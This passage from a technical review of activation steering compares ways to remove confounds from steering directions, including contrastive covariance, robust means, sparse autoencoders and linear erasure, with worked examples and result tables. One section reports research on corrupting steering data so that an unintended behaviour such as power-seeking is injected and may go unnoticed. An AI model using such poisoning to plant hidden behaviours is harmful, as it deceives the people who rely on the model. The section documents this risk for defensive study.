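| No steering | 79.5 | 0.17 | 60.7 | 23.2 |
| Prompting | 71.9 | 1.03 | 70.4 | 76.7 |
| Difference of means | 84.8 | 0.48 | 77.2 | 78.9 |
| Contrastive covariance, k = 32 and r = 1 | 89.3 | 0.70 | 76.5 | 88.7 |
| Contrastive covariance, tuned | 92.2 | 0.84 | 82.4 | 89.4 |

Prompting beat the tuned method on AxBench in all three models. It scored between 0.97 and 1.05, while the tuned method scored 0.78 in Llama and 0.84 in Gemma. So when a topic can be named in an instruction, prompting works better than even a cleaned steering direction. On the other three benchmarks, the tuned method beat prompting in every model.

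Part of the method's lead over other steering methods comes from tuning, since the difference of means has no k or r to adjust. With k and r fixed, the method still beat every other steering method in 10 of the 12 combinations, but it scored slightly below the difference of means on Gemma's personality traits. In a human study, 23 raters scored 296 responses to AxBench instructions. They ranked the five conditions (four steering methods and no steering) in the same order as the language model judge did.

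Xenos and colleagues also tested projection separately from centring on AxBench. Projecting the plain difference of means into the subspace raised its score by 0.28 to 0.36 points, and projecting the centred mean raised its score by 0.17 to 0.19 points. Projection therefore helps on ordinary data as well as on a dataset with a planted confound.

It is less certain how much of this comes from removing confounds. The tuning selected r = 0 for 5 of the 21 combinations of emotion and model, including anger and sadness in Llama. At r = 0, the method ignores the other concepts' scatter and keeps the directions along which the target's own texts scatter most, so any advantage must come from something else, such as less noise. For some AxBench concepts, the tuning chose values of up to 300. Such a wide range makes sense if the right r depends on overlap and imbalance, as in the worked example, but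 the tuning maximized the steering score rather than minimizing the confound.

### When the reference texts vary in the wrong way

Removing components of neutral text works as intended only if the neutral text varies along the confound but not along the concept. Contrastive covariance steering has nearly the same requirement for the texts for other concepts. Their scatter must be large along the confound relative to the target's, and small along the concept.

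Both conditions can fail together. Suppose someone takes replies from a customer-service desk as neutral text for the politeness direction. None of them is emotional and all are about the same length, but half are polite and half are curt. Their variance is 0.26 along v_c and 0.01 perpendicular to it, so the first principal component is v_c, the concept itself. Projecting it out of d = (1.48, 0.64) leaves

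(0, 0.64) = 0.8·v_s − 0.48·v_c

The vector still contains the whole length confound, and its politeness component has changed sign. Using it to steer towards politeness would make the text longer and less polite.

Emotions are a favourable case because text without strong emotion is easy to find or generate. Replies that do not vary in politeness, helpfulness or truthfulness are much harder to find, since almost any reply has some degree of each. A researcher could instead hold the concept at one level, for instance by using only curt replies of many lengths. But that requires labels for the concept, and the replies still have to vary in the features that confound the contrast set.

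When the reference is other concepts, the resulting direction depends on which concepts are chosen. Take a collection of many emotions, half pleasant and half unpleasant, and let the vector for joy be p + q, where p is the pleasantness it shares with the other pleasant emotions, q is specific to joy, and the two are perpendicular and equally long. Every emotion in the collection lies equally far from the common centre along p, on one side or the other, so the other emotions scatter along p as much as joy does. If variation within each emotion is negligible and k = 1, the method returns p + q at r = 0, 0.62·p + q at r = 1, and 0.10·p + q at r = 10, where the direction for joy has hardly any pleasantness in it. If joy were the only pleasant emotion in the collection, the others would scatter little along p, and the same texts about joy would give a direction that keeps p.

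Adding more concepts therefore doesn't always help. When Xenos and colleagues varied the number of other concepts from 0 to 50, most of the gain came from the first five to ten. The score peaked at 20 and was lower at 50, a drop they attributed to noise or to concepts correlated with the target.

The opposite error occurs when the confound comes from the source of the target's texts. If the polite texts are business letters and the texts for all the other concepts are short forum posts, length does not vary among the other concepts, so it adds nothing to their scatter. The method then does not penalise v_s, and the steering direction still includes the length difference between the letters and the posts.

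### Robust averages

Robust statistics might offer a way to clean the direction without reference texts. A robust mean estimator computes an average that a limited number of bad data points cannot move far. In *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering*, Anderson, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) replaced the ordinary means in the difference of means with robust estimates. They tested three models of 3 to 7 billion parameters on six behaviours, with 800 training pairs per behaviour, and corrupted a growing share of the pairs in three ways.

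Replacing texts with random strings of characters did little harm. Swapping the labels of a fraction ε of the pairs mostly shortened the vector, as one would expect, because the difference of means becomes

(1 − ε)·Δμ − ε·Δμ = (1 − 2ε)·Δμ

At ε = 0.2 the vector keeps its direction and 60% of its length, and a larger steering strength makes up for the shorter length. Replacing pairs with pairs for another behaviour was more damaging. The resulting vector is (1 − ε)·Δμ + ε·Δμ′, where Δμ′ is the other behaviour's difference of means, so it also steers towards that behaviour. Steering generally withstood corruption of up to 10–20% of the data, but Anderson and colleagues warn that an injected behaviour may go unnoticed because steering still changes the intended one.

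The estimator that worked best, by Lee and Valiant, uses the ordinary mean to locate the central part of the data, then takes a weighted average in which points outside that part count less the farther away they are. It matched the vector from clean data with up to 30% random text, and did nearly as well with swapped labels and with injected behaviours that pointed away from the intended one. Most other robust estimators gave almost the same vector as the ordinary mean, and some found no outliers. Anderson and colleagues think this is because the activations are not normally distributed and have more dimensions than there are texts. Using ten times as many training pairs did not solve the problem.

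The Lee–Valiant estimator was less reliable when the injected behaviour resembled the intended one. When power-seeking examples were mixed into a wealth-seeking set, it moved the vector closer to power-seeking than the ordinary mean did, because it treated the genuine wealth-seeking examples as outliers.

A confound present in most of a contrast set produces this kind of error systematically. A robust method estimates the mean of the typical texts, and in the worked example the typical polite text is long. Before noise, the mean of the polite group is 0.1 away from the long texts and 0.9 away from the short ones, so the short polite texts look like outliers, as do the long impolite ones. These outliers are the texts that break the association between politeness and length. Halving their weight raises the share of long texts from 90% to 95% in the polite group and lowers it from 10% to 5%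 in the impolite group, so the coefficient on v_s rises from 0.8 to 0.89. Discarding them raises the coefficient to 1, and the resulting direction, v_c + v_s, includes the full confound.

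## Splitting a direction into sparse features

Projecting a nuisance subspace out of a steering direction does not show which features were removed. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) could make them visible. An SAE is a small, separate network that rewrites each activation of a language model as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Many of these directions correspond to features people can name, such as urgency or computer code. If a steering direction is a sum of such features, a researcher can inspect the list, delete the features that do not belong to the concept, and add up the rest, without having to anticipate the confounds.

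### Encoder, decoder and sparsity

An SAE has two parts. The encoder turns an activation h into a long list of numbers, and the decoder rebuilds the activation from them:

f(h) = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = b_dec + Σⱼ fⱼ(h)·wⱼ

Each entry fⱼ is called a latent, and wⱼ is its direction in activation space. The function σ sets negative values to zero, and in many designs small positive values too, so latents are never negative. Training keeps the reconstruction ĥ close to h while allowing only a few nonzero latents per activation. One SAE for Llama 3.1 8B has 131,072 latents for activations of 4,096 numbers.

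If the dictionary in the worked example contains v_c for politeness and v_s for length, the steering direction is v_c + 0.8·v_s, and deleting the length term leaves exactly v_c. Orthogonal projection would subtract 1.4·v_s instead. The SAE can avoid this overcorrection because its encoder weights need not equal its decoder directions. Here the encoder weights (1, −0.75) and (0, 1.25) give the correct coefficients, 1 and 0.8.

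### Why an ordinary SAE misreads a steering vector

The simplest way to split a finished steering vector into features is to encode it with an SAE trained on ordinary activations. Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024), in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, showed that the resulting latents are misleading. They computed a difference-of-means vector for corrigibility from 340 prompt pairs in Gemma 2 2B and encoded it with a public SAE. For comparison, they encoded a vector of zeros, which contains no features. Four of the five most active latents were the same for both vectors, and the top one had a value of 95.0 for the steering vector and 89.1 for the zeros. A steering vector is much shorter than an activation, so the active latents mostly reflect the encoder's bias, b_enc.

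Ordinary activations share a mean that is strongly negative along that top latent's encoder direction, and the SAE learned a bias of +86 to offset it. Taking a difference of means removes this shared mean, so the bias has nothing to offset. Lengthening the steering vector does not solve the problem because it does not restore the shared mean.

Their other objection is that a latent cannot be negative, so the SAE cannot represent a feature's decrease from the negative to the positive texts. Of the latents active on either side of the corrigibility pairs, 51.2% were more active on the negative side. For such a decrease, the SAE may even activate an unrelated latent. Latent 14004 was strongly active only on the negative prompts, so the steering vector points away from its direction. That direction has a cosine of −0.82 with the direction of latent 3517, so the SAE included latent 3517 in its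 decomposition of the vector, even though that latent was rarely active on either side.

Mayne and colleagues suggest encoding the two sides of each pair separately and subtracting the results. Every input to the SAE is then an ordinary activation, and the differences can be negative. This requires two reconstructions per pair, each with its own error.

Separate encoding does not clean the direction by itself, though. Let f̄⁺ and f̄⁻ be the average latents of the texts with and without the concept, and ē⁺ and ē⁻ the average reconstruction errors h − ĥ. Decoding the difference gives

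Σⱼ (f̄ⱼ⁺ − f̄ⱼ⁻)·wⱼ = d − (ē⁺ − ē⁻)

This is the ordinary difference of means minus the part the SAE failed to reconstruct. Only the choice of which latents to keep, enlarge or delete can systematically remove confounds.

### Enlarging the latents that separate the groups

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, choose latents by how well they separate the two groups. They give each latent the score

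|f̄ⱼ⁺ − f̄ⱼ⁻| / (σⱼ⁺² + σⱼ⁻²)

where σⱼ⁺² and σⱼ⁻² are the latent's variances within the groups. They multiply the k latents with the highest scores by a factor m, decode, add back the original reconstruction error, and compute a steering direction from the altered activations. For the difference of means, this gives

d′ = d + (m − 1)·Σ (f̄ⱼ⁺ − f̄ⱼ⁻)·wⱼ, summed over the k selected latents

The method therefore keeps every part of d. Zhao and colleagues tried factors from 10 to 100, which make the unselected part small relative to the rest.

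The experiments covered six concepts, including sycophancy, positive product reviews and left-leaning political speech, with 50 prompts for each. The table gives the average percentage-point increase in the share of outputs that showed the concept.

| Direction | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 19.0 | 9.0 |
| Difference of means, selected latents enlarged | 25.7 | 10.0 |
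| Classifier weights | 9.7 | 6.7 |
| Classifier weights, selected latents enlarged | 18.7 | 10.3 |

For the difference of means, the gain is about three more successful prompts per concept in Llama and less than one in Gemma. Part of the gain may come from a larger search, since Zhao and colleagues tried up to 35 combinations of k and m in Llama, while the ordinary directions have neither setting to tune. When they enlarged the unselected latents instead, steering usually became weaker but sometimes worked about as well. They attribute the exceptions to features spread over several latents, which would mean that the latents treated as noise include part of the concept.

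Selecting latents this way can also keep a confound, because a confound separates the groups too. In the worked example, suppose one latent equals c and another equals s, each with added noise of variance 0.01. The politeness latent scores 1/0.02 = 50 and the length latent scores 0.8/0.20 = 4. With k = 1 and m = 10, the method enlarges only the politeness latent, and the length added per unit of politeness falls from 0.8 to 0.08. With k = 2, it enlarges both latents equally, so the length added per unit of politeness stays at 0.8. The experiments used values of k from 50 to 50,000.

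The confound can score higher than the concept. Politeness takes many forms, so its latent may vary a lot among polite texts. If its standard deviation within each group were 0.4, its score would be 1/0.32 = 3.1, below the score for length. Selecting one latent and multiplying it by 10 would then produce v_c + 8·v_s, a direction that mainly changes length. The score also depends on a latent's scale, since doubling all of a latent's activations halves its score without changing how well it separates the groups.

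### Choosing latents by their explanations

Selecting latents by activation statistics can also favour trivial features. In *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference in Language Model Steering* (Xie, 2025), many of the most active latents reflected features such as punctuation rather than the instruction under study. One can instead select latents by meaning, using the short descriptions that language models write for them.

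Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Steering Through Sparse Autoencoder-Based Vector Refinement*, take this approach for contrast sets of only 50 pairs:

1. They encode both sides of each pair and keep the latents that are more active, on average, on the side with the target behaviour.
2. GPT-4o-mini reads each latent's explanation and judges whether it is relevant to the behaviour.
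3. They average the directions of the irrelevant latents into a noise vector, weighting each by its mean activation on the texts with the behaviour.
4. They search the rest of the dictionary for latents whose explanations resemble those of the relevant latents and not those of the irrelevant ones. After another check by the language model, they average these into a useful vector.

The refined direction is

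v′ = α₁·v − α₂·v_noise + α₃·v_useful

with the three weights tuned for each behaviour. For a preference for immediate rewards, the relevant explanations included "themes related to urgency and limited time", while the irrelevant ones included numbers and expressions of gratitude. Across five behaviours, the model judged an average of 104 latents irrelevant and only 7.6 relevant, and the search added 10.4 more.

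The next table shows the average share of open-ended answers with the target behaviour in Llama 3 8B Instruct.

| Direction | Answers with the behaviour |
|---|---|
| No steering | 37.6% |
| Difference of means | 45.6% |
| Noise vector subtracted | 49.2% |
| Useful vector added | 52.8% |
| Both | 56.4% |

Two thirds of the improvement comes from adding features that the contrast set did not supply. Adding them may be a good way to build a stronger direction from little data, but it does not correct for a confound. Subtracting the noise vector alone gained 3.6 points, or nine of the 250 test answers.

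The noise vector is also a rough estimate of what contaminates the direction. Suppose an irrelevant latent averages 5.0 in the texts with the behaviour and 4.9 in the texts without it. It contributes 0.1 to the difference of means, but its weight in the noise vector is proportional to 5.0, so subtracting that vector can push the latent well below its normal level. The method also leaves out latents that are more active on the negative side, which were about half of the active latents in the corrigibility pairs of Mayne and colleagues. For example, if the negative texts are rude and contain more slang, the steering direction points away from slang, but the slang latent is left out of the noise vector.

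Explanations also do not reliably predict what a latent does. Xie found two latents that were highly active on prompts with an instruction to write in lower case, but not on the same prompts without it. Their explanations concerned things like audio and punctuation, yet adding either one to a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model produced lower-case answers in 91–92% of cases, compared with 96% for the difference of means. A judge who relied on the explanations would probably have discarded both. For JSON formatting, by contrast, Xie found three latents whose explanations mentioned JSON, but steering with them succeeded in 44%, 26% and 0% of cases.

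Steering with the difference of means reached a 98% success rate on the JSON task, but every output began with the string "fastjson", an artefact that the success rate alone would not show.

### Training on differences and naming parts by steering

*Disentangling Steering Vectors* presents a method called Steering Vector Dissection, which trains a new SAE on the differences between activations with and without the concept. This replaces the ordinary SAE dictionary and the existing explanations of its features. The main example contrasts answers to biomedical research questions with answers to general instructions.

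For each token in the positive texts, the method finds the negative token in the batch with the most similar activation and subtracts that activation from the positive token's. Several positive tokens can be matched to the same negative token. This step could weaken some confounds. If length strongly affects activations, tokens from long polite texts will tend to be paired with tokens from long impolite texts, which approximates conditioning on length without needing length labels. But matching by similarity also tends to select tokens from negative texts that partly share the concept. The paper does not test how the pairing affects confounds.

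The SAE has only 16 latents, with about four active per difference, and its decoder has no bias. The rebuilt difference is therefore a sum of the 16 directions with non-negative weights:

x̂ = Σⱼ fⱼ(x)·wⱼ

The researchers name each direction by adding it to the model's activations while the model answers general questions, and having a language model describe how the answers differ from unsteered ones. They then use language models to identify and remove directions that are irrelevant to the positive texts, directions whose effects on new answers poorly match their descriptions, and duplicates. In Qwen2.5 7B, four directions remained at the later of the two layers tested, representing cell signalling, medical treatment, research studies and disease.

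A researcher can then choose which features to use. To make a model discuss medicine, they might keep the features for treatment and disease but drop the research framing, which probably comes from the style of the source texts. They would keep that framing if they wanted the model to write like a biomedical researcher.

To test each direction's consistency, a judge named the most prominent concept the direction introduced in each of 128 answers. The score is the average cosine similarity between text embeddings of those names, so similar names give a higher score. The table compares the difference of means with the surviving directions for the biomedical data. Singular value decomposition (SVD) finds perpendicular directions that account for as much of the activation differences as possible. The last column replaces the SAE's directions with randomly chosen activation differences.

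| Model and layer | Difference of means | SAE | SVD | Random differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, layer 13 | 0.185 | 0.331 | 0.396 | 0.209 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, layer 20 | 0.205 | 0.329 | 0.452 | 0.187 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 15 | 0.176 | 0.455 | 0.554 | 0.249 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 23 | 0.143 | 0.406 | 0.325 | 0.389 |

The SAE's parts are clearly more consistent than the whole vector, but SVD scored higher in three of the four rows. Part of the advantage over the difference of means comes from the filtering, which favours directions with consistent effects. However, the SAE supplied more usable directions than random differences did. Across the paper's two datasets, 36 of the SAE's 128 candidates passed the filter, compared with 13 of the 128 random differences.

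A direction can be consistent without carrying the intended concept. In the worked example, the pure length direction v_s would score very well because it makes every answer longer. One of the surviving biomedical directions mainly increased the use of the word "patients". The score helps find separate parts, but someone still has to judge whether each belongs to the concept.

Training the SAE on differences largely resolves the objection about unfamiliar inputs. Neither the training data nor the steering vector contains the common mean, so the encoder's bias does not have to offset it. The steering vector is still shorter than the individual differences, but after rescaling, the SAE reconstructed it with an average cosine similarity of 0.96. This check is necessary but not demanding, because the training differences average to something close to the steering vector. A faithful reconstruction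 also keeps all of the vector's confounds.

The objection about signs also becomes less serious. The latents are still non-negative, but the dictionary can learn a direction that points away from a feature. If polite texts contain less slang, a latent with a positive value can represent "less slang". If some pairs gain slang and others lose it, the SAE needs one latent for more slang and another for less.

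Several decompositions may fit equally well. According to the paper, the parts depend on the SAE's random starting values, the training sample and the number of latents. A second training run produced similar themes but divided them differently. In one test on the paper's other dataset, increasing the dictionary from 16 to 128 latents raised the number of surviving directions from 7 to 33, and these were more specific. The researcher therefore chooses how finely to divide the concept. Whether narrower parts are closer to the true features is a question of identifiability.

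Removing a part also brings back the problem of overlap. The paper projects the unwanted direction out of the difference of means instead of deleting its term from the sum. The projection changed the model's behaviour in the expected direction, mainly at the earlier layers, but it gives up the main mathematical advantage of a decomposition.

### Whether sparse features give cleaner directions

Image models allow a more controlled comparison, because researchers can label the concepts in a picture or add them artificially. *SWORDBENCH* (Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) estimated concept directions with and without SAEs and projected them out of a picture's final representation. It then measured how much this harmed a classifier on pictures without the concept, where removing a direction for that concept alone should do almost no harm.

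One test used face photographs labeled for 39 attributes, such as smiling or baldness, and a classifier that predicted whether the person was male. Another added watermarks to pictures, which lowered a classifier's accuracy, and measured how much of that loss remained after removing the watermark direction. The table shows the face results from DINOv2 and, in the last column, the results of two watermark tests from SigLIP, another vision model.

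| Direction | Accuracy lost on faces without the attribute (points) | Highest cosine with another attribute's direction | Watermark loss remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 15.3 | 0.82 | 11%, 19% |
| Difference of means from SAE latents | 16.2 | 0.84 | 24%, 56% |
| Classifier on 16 selected latents | 0.42 | 0.64 | 65%, 66% |
| Latents weighted by separation | 0.01 | 1.00 | 24%, 66% |
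| Linear support vector machine, no SAE | 0.02 | 0.17 | 39%, 69% |

The first two rows agree with the formula for unfiltered latents. Encoding, averaging and decoding returned nearly the same direction, with the same side effects. Many attributes, such as baldness, are more common in one sex, so their directions probably also contain the difference between male and female faces. Zaigrajew and colleagues conclude that SAE representations need filtering to be useful.

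Filtering reduced the harm on faces almost to zero, but a support vector machine did as well without an SAE. The latents weighted by separation did little harm, but this does not show that they were precise, because their directions for different attributes were almost identical. Removing "smiling" and removing "bald" changed the representation in nearly the same way. All three methods that did little harm on faces also left more of the watermark's effect than the ordinary difference of means did. Removing a direction can do little harm because it changes little that the classifier uses, including the feature one wanted to remove.

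## What removal takes away and what it leaves behind

In image tests by Zaigrajew and colleagues, removing some directions barely harmed the classifier but left much of the watermark's effect in place. Researchers disagree about how general this trade-off is. Removing a confound can remove part of the concept too, though some projections limit the damage. Removal can also be incomplete, because a feature may survive in a form that linear tests miss, and two behaviours may stay linked even when their directions are perpendicular.

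### Why a probe picks up wanted features

*Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) analyses methods that locate a confound by training a classifier to detect it. One of these, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), trains a linear probe for the confound, projects the probe's weight vector out of every activation, and repeats this until new probes can no longer detect the confound. This is safe only if each probe relies only on the confound. The paper proves that a probe may also use features of the wanted concept, even when those features don't improve its accuracy.

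Their lemma sets up conditions that should favour a clean probe:

- The activation splits into separate coordinates, z_p for the confound and z_m for the wanted concept, and is centred on zero.
- The coordinates z_p alone separate the two confound labels perfectly.
- Among all classifiers that use only z_p, take the one with the largest margin, which is the distance from the boundary to the nearest texts. For those nearest texts, z_m also separates the confound labels.

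Under these conditions, the largest-margin classifier on all coordinates gives some weight to z_m. So does logistic regression trained long enough on separable data, because it approaches the largest-margin classifier.

Adding a small weight ε on z_m to the clean classifier, in the direction that separates the nearest texts, moves the scores of those texts away from the boundary in proportion to ε. A text's distance from the boundary is its score divided by the norm of the weights, which grows only in proportion to ε². Other texts may move closer to the boundary, but if ε is small enough they stay farther away than the nearest texts were. The margin therefore increases, so the clean classifier does not have the largest margin.

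An example in which politeness and length are perpendicular coordinates shows the effect on removal. Most texts follow the usual association between the two, and the exceptions are very long or very short.

| Text | Politeness | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Polite and long | 1 | 1 |
| Impolite and short | −1 | −1 |
| Impolite and long | −1 | 2 |
| Polite and short | 1 | −2 |

A length classifier that uses only the length coordinate makes no errors and has a margin of 1. The texts nearest its boundary are the polite long ones and the impolite short ones, which politeness separates equally well. The largest-margin classifier therefore has weights proportional to (1, 2), with a margin of 1.34. Projecting out the direction (1, 2) turns a unit of politeness, (1, 0), into (0.8, −0.4), and a unit of length, (0, 1), into (−0.4, 0.2). The politeness coordinate now depends on length, so a polite text with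 a length of 3 would appear impolite. A second round of INLP would remove the only remaining direction.

A probe can be clean without contradicting the lemma. If the exceptions had lengths of 1 and −1 like the other texts, they would also be among the nearest texts, politeness would no longer separate those texts by length, and the probe would be clean. Balancing the counts of the four kinds of text would not clean the probe, because the largest-margin classifier depends only on where the texts lie. Balancing does help a difference of means, which points exactly along length when all four kinds are equally common. When 90% of texts follow the association, the difference of means contains 0.73 units of politeness per unit of length, more than the probe's 0.5.

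In 2022, Kumar and colleagues tested removal on four datasets: natural language inference, sentiment analysis, detection of mentions in tweets, and a synthetic task. As the association between confound and task grew stronger, INLP removed more of the task's own features, until the classifier was guessing at random. Even when the original classifier did not use the confound, INLP either made it do so or lowered its accuracy. On most datasets, adversarial training, which penalises a network when a probe can detect the confound, left about as much of the confound as ordinary training did.

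These experiments projected activations, often many times. Editing a steering vector once does less damage. In the example, the politeness vector (1, 0) becomes (0.8, −0.4), which keeps 89% of its length, but adding it shortens the text by half a unit for each unit of politeness gained. Removal also worked well when Xenos and colleagues planted a topic in their data. Projecting out the labelled topic direction brought the steering score back to slightly above its level on the natural mix of topics.

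To measure the damage in a particular case, one could estimate a reference vector from balanced data and compare its effects with those of the edited vector at several strengths, measuring the politeness and length of the replies separately. If the edited vector is only shorter, a larger α makes up for the loss. If no strength produces the same politeness without changing the length of the replies or making them less coherent, the edit has removed something needed for steering or added an unwanted component.

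### Protecting a chosen task direction

Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, developed SPLINCE, the variant of linear erasure that preserves the covariance with a task label. Their preprint calls it SPLICE, while later work such as *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) uses the name SPLINCE. For a confound label s and a concept label c, the projection P has to satisfy

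P·Cov(h, s) = 0 and P·Cov(h, c) = Cov(h, c)

The first equation is the condition for linear erasure, which LEACE also meets, and the second preserves the concept. Among all matrices that satisfy both, SPLINCE uses the one that changes the activations least. Under perfect confounding no such matrix exists, because the two covariances then point in the same direction.

Holstege and colleagues also proved that LEACE and SPLINCE lead to identical predictions if one trains a new linear classifier on the projected activations without penalizing its weights. Both remove the same directions, and an invertible linear map turns the output of one into the output of the other, so the new classifier can compensate for the difference. SPLINCE therefore preserves no linear information that LEACE destroys. Its advantage is that it keeps the remaining information in the directions an existing classifier already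 uses, which matters in a language model because the later layers stay fixed.

Holstege and colleagues tested this on the last layer of three Llama models with prompts about professions, such as "the plumber wanted that". Some professions suggest a gender by stereotype, like plumber, and others by definition, like waitress. They wanted to remove the stereotype information and keep the factual information. They measured the factor by which the odds of "he" over "she" as the next word change when a profession's stereotype score or factual score rises by one unit. A factor of 1 means no dependence. All three projections reduced the stereotype effect from 3.6–4.0 to 0.8–0.9, which is a slight overcorrection because it is below 1. The table gives the factual effect.

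| Projection | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.7 | 20.2 | 19.0 |
| Orthogonal projection | 5.9 | 4.8 | 3.5 |
| LEACE | 12.1 | 16.3 | 7.7 |
| SPLINCE | 24.3 | 33.2 | 13.4 |

Orthogonal projection and LEACE clearly damaged the wanted information. SPLINCE, which preserves a covariance at one layer, avoided most of this damage but did not keep the model's behaviour constant. The factual effect rose by more than half in both Llama 2 models and fell by 29% in Llama 3.

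The original worked example, where v_c and v_s overlap, shows how such a change can arise. The pooled differences are d = v_c + 0.8·v_s for politeness and d_s = v_s + 0.8·v_c for length, so v_c = (d − 0.8·d_s)/0.36. SPLINCE sets d_s to zero and leaves d unchanged, so it turns v_c into d/0.36, or about 2.8·d. Steering with the clean vector v_c while applying SPLINCE during generation would therefore produce an amplified push that includes the whole length confound.

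Holstege and colleagues note that one can protect other directions instead of the covariance with the task. Protecting v_c would keep the steering vector clean. But a researcher who knows v_c can steer with it directly, and needs the projection only to also remove length from the model's own activations. SPLINCE sometimes fails in middle layers, where steering usually takes place, and Holstege and colleagues have no theory of when it should outperform LEACE. A useful test would apply both methods at a steering layer during generation, on prompts where the concept and the confound are independent, and measure each in the output.

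### Traces that linear erasure leaves

A linear classifier cannot detect a feature once both groups have the same mean activation, but the groups can still differ in other ways. Suppose long texts have the activations (1, 1) and (−1, −1), equally often, and short texts have (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both groups average (0, 0), so no linear probe can tell them apart. Their covariances differ, because the two coordinates have the same sign in long texts and opposite signs in short ones. The quantity

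|x + y| − |x − y|

is 2 for every long text and −2 for every short one. A network can compute it with four ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs and replace negative ones with zero, because |a| = ReLU(a) + ReLU(−a). One layer after a perfect linear erasure, length can therefore be linearly readable again.

Fel and colleagues observed this in the vision model DINOv2. They trained it on Waterbirds pictures in which bird type and background were perfectly associated, and applied LEACE to the background at layer 9 while the whole model continued to train. At that layer, the original background direction had an AUC of 0.44 and a new linear probe had 0.59, both close to chance (0.5), while a nonlinear probe scored above 0.98. Within two layers, both the direction and a linear probe could detect the background again. LEACE had equalised the mean activations for land and water backgrounds, but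 their covariances still had different orientations.

In a smaller experiment, Fel and colleagues trained a network on six wanted inputs and one unwanted input, then projected out the unwanted input's covariance direction at a middle layer and kept training. When they left the projection fixed, a linear probe could again read the unwanted input perfectly from other directions within 100 steps. When they recomputed the projection every 20 steps, the linear probe eventually explained only 12–27% of the unwanted input's variance just before each update, while a nonlinear probe explained 95–96%. The network still used the unwanted input. Its accuracy right after an erasure was 79%, which is practically the best possible with all seven inputs, while the best possible without the unwanted input is at most 61%.

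They then repeated the experiment with only a linear output layer, which cannot read a nonlinear trace, after the projection. Accuracy fell to chance. Each time the network rebuilt the unwanted input, it did so along the direction that the output layer used for the wanted inputs, so each new erasure also removed some of the wanted information, and repeated erasure destroyed it.

### What carries over to a frozen language model

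Steering leaves a model's weights unchanged, so the model cannot learn to move a confound into new directions or strengthen a nonlinear trace of it. But such a trace can exist without training. In the small network with random initial weights, a nonlinear probe still explained 94–95% of the unwanted input's variance after linear erasure. During training, the trace grew stronger and the later layer learned to use it. The later layers of a frozen language model may or may not already respond to such a trace, and the Waterbirds result doesn't show which is true because that model kept training.

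Most of the adjustments covered so far change only the steering vector. Adding the same vector to every activation shifts all texts equally, so the differences between them and their covariances stay the same at that layer. A linear probe that could predict text length before the shift still can if its threshold is adjusted, and a nonlinear probe can if the added vector is first subtracted from its input. The edit should therefore be judged by whether the edited vector changes the length of the output, not by whether a probe can still detect length in the activations.

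Nonlinear traces can also matter in steering. In the previous example, long and short texts do not differ on average along the vector (−2, 0), but adding it to all four activations would change how a later layer using |x + y| − |x − y| reads two of them. The long text at (1, 1) moves to (−1, 1) and would be read as short, while the short text at (1, −1) moves to (−1, −1) and would be read as long. The other two readings do not change, and the average stays at zero. If a language model used such a code, a steering vector with no linear length component could lengthen some replies and shorten others, so researchers should measure the change for each prompt as well as the average.

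A simple experiment is still missing for erasure during generation. One could apply LEACE for length at a single layer of a frozen model, test that layer with a nonlinear probe and the next few layers with new linear probes, and check whether replies still follow requests for a short or long answer. If the linear probes could recover length but the replies ignored the requests, the remaining length information would matter little in practice. If the replies still followed the requests, the model would be using that information or information that reaches the reply by another route, such as from other token positions.

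### Perpendicular directions and linked behaviours

Xenos and colleagues cite two papers for the claim that making directions perpendicular does not make behaviours independent. In one of them, *Do Personality Traits Interfere?* (2026), Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim steered two models towards high and low levels of the Big Five personality traits. They compared the original trait directions with several adjusted versions. The strictest version makes all five directions perpendicular at once, so the order of the traits does not matter. GPT-4o-mini rated the models' answers to personality interviews from 1 to 5. The table gives the difference in ratings between steering up and steering down, averaged over the five traits, using absolute values for unintended changes.

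| Model | Directions | Intended trait | Most affected other trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Original | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | Perpendicular | 3.1 | 2.9 |
| Ministral 8B | Original | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| Ministral 8B | Perpendicular | 2.3 | 2.2 |

Making the directions perpendicular reduced the largest side effect by only 7% in Llama and 15% in Ministral. In seven of the ten combinations of model and trait, steering still affected the same other trait most and shifted it the same way. Steering towards openness in Llama, for example, lowered neuroticism by 3.5 points with the original direction and by 3.0 with the perpendicular one.

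Bhandari and colleagues found that the intended effects hardly weakened, whereas *Activation-Space Personality Steering*, an earlier paper by an overlapping team, reported a large loss. They found that fluency fell instead. For extraversion, fluency ratings dropped from 4.9 to 3.8 when steering up and from 4.3 to 3.6 when steering down. The higher ratings come from the earlier paper, so other differences between the two studies may have contributed to the drop.

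The mathematics gives one reason why perpendicular directions need not act independently. Let g be the gradient of a behaviour's score in the output with respect to the activation. For a small push, adding α·v changes that score by about

α·(g·v)

A steering vector perpendicular to the behaviour's own direction is not necessarily perpendicular to the gradient g. In the original worked example, a model that separates politeness from length perfectly has the length gradient g = (0, 1.25). The inner product of g with the projected vector (0.64, −0.48) is −0.6, the length change calculated earlier. Projecting d = (1.48, 0.64) off g instead of v_s would give (1.48, 0), which changes only politeness. In a real model, the gradient varies from text to text and the approximation fails under a strong push, so no single projection can guarantee that length stays the same.

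The gradient also explains why side effects need not be symmetric. The effect of behaviour A's vector on behaviour B depends on that vector and B's gradient, while the reverse effect depends on B's vector and A's gradient. *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions* (Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues, 2026) found such asymmetries. In Gemma 2 9B, removing the directions for refusing deceptive requests strongly affected how the model handled sexual or harmful ones, but the reverse effects were minimal.

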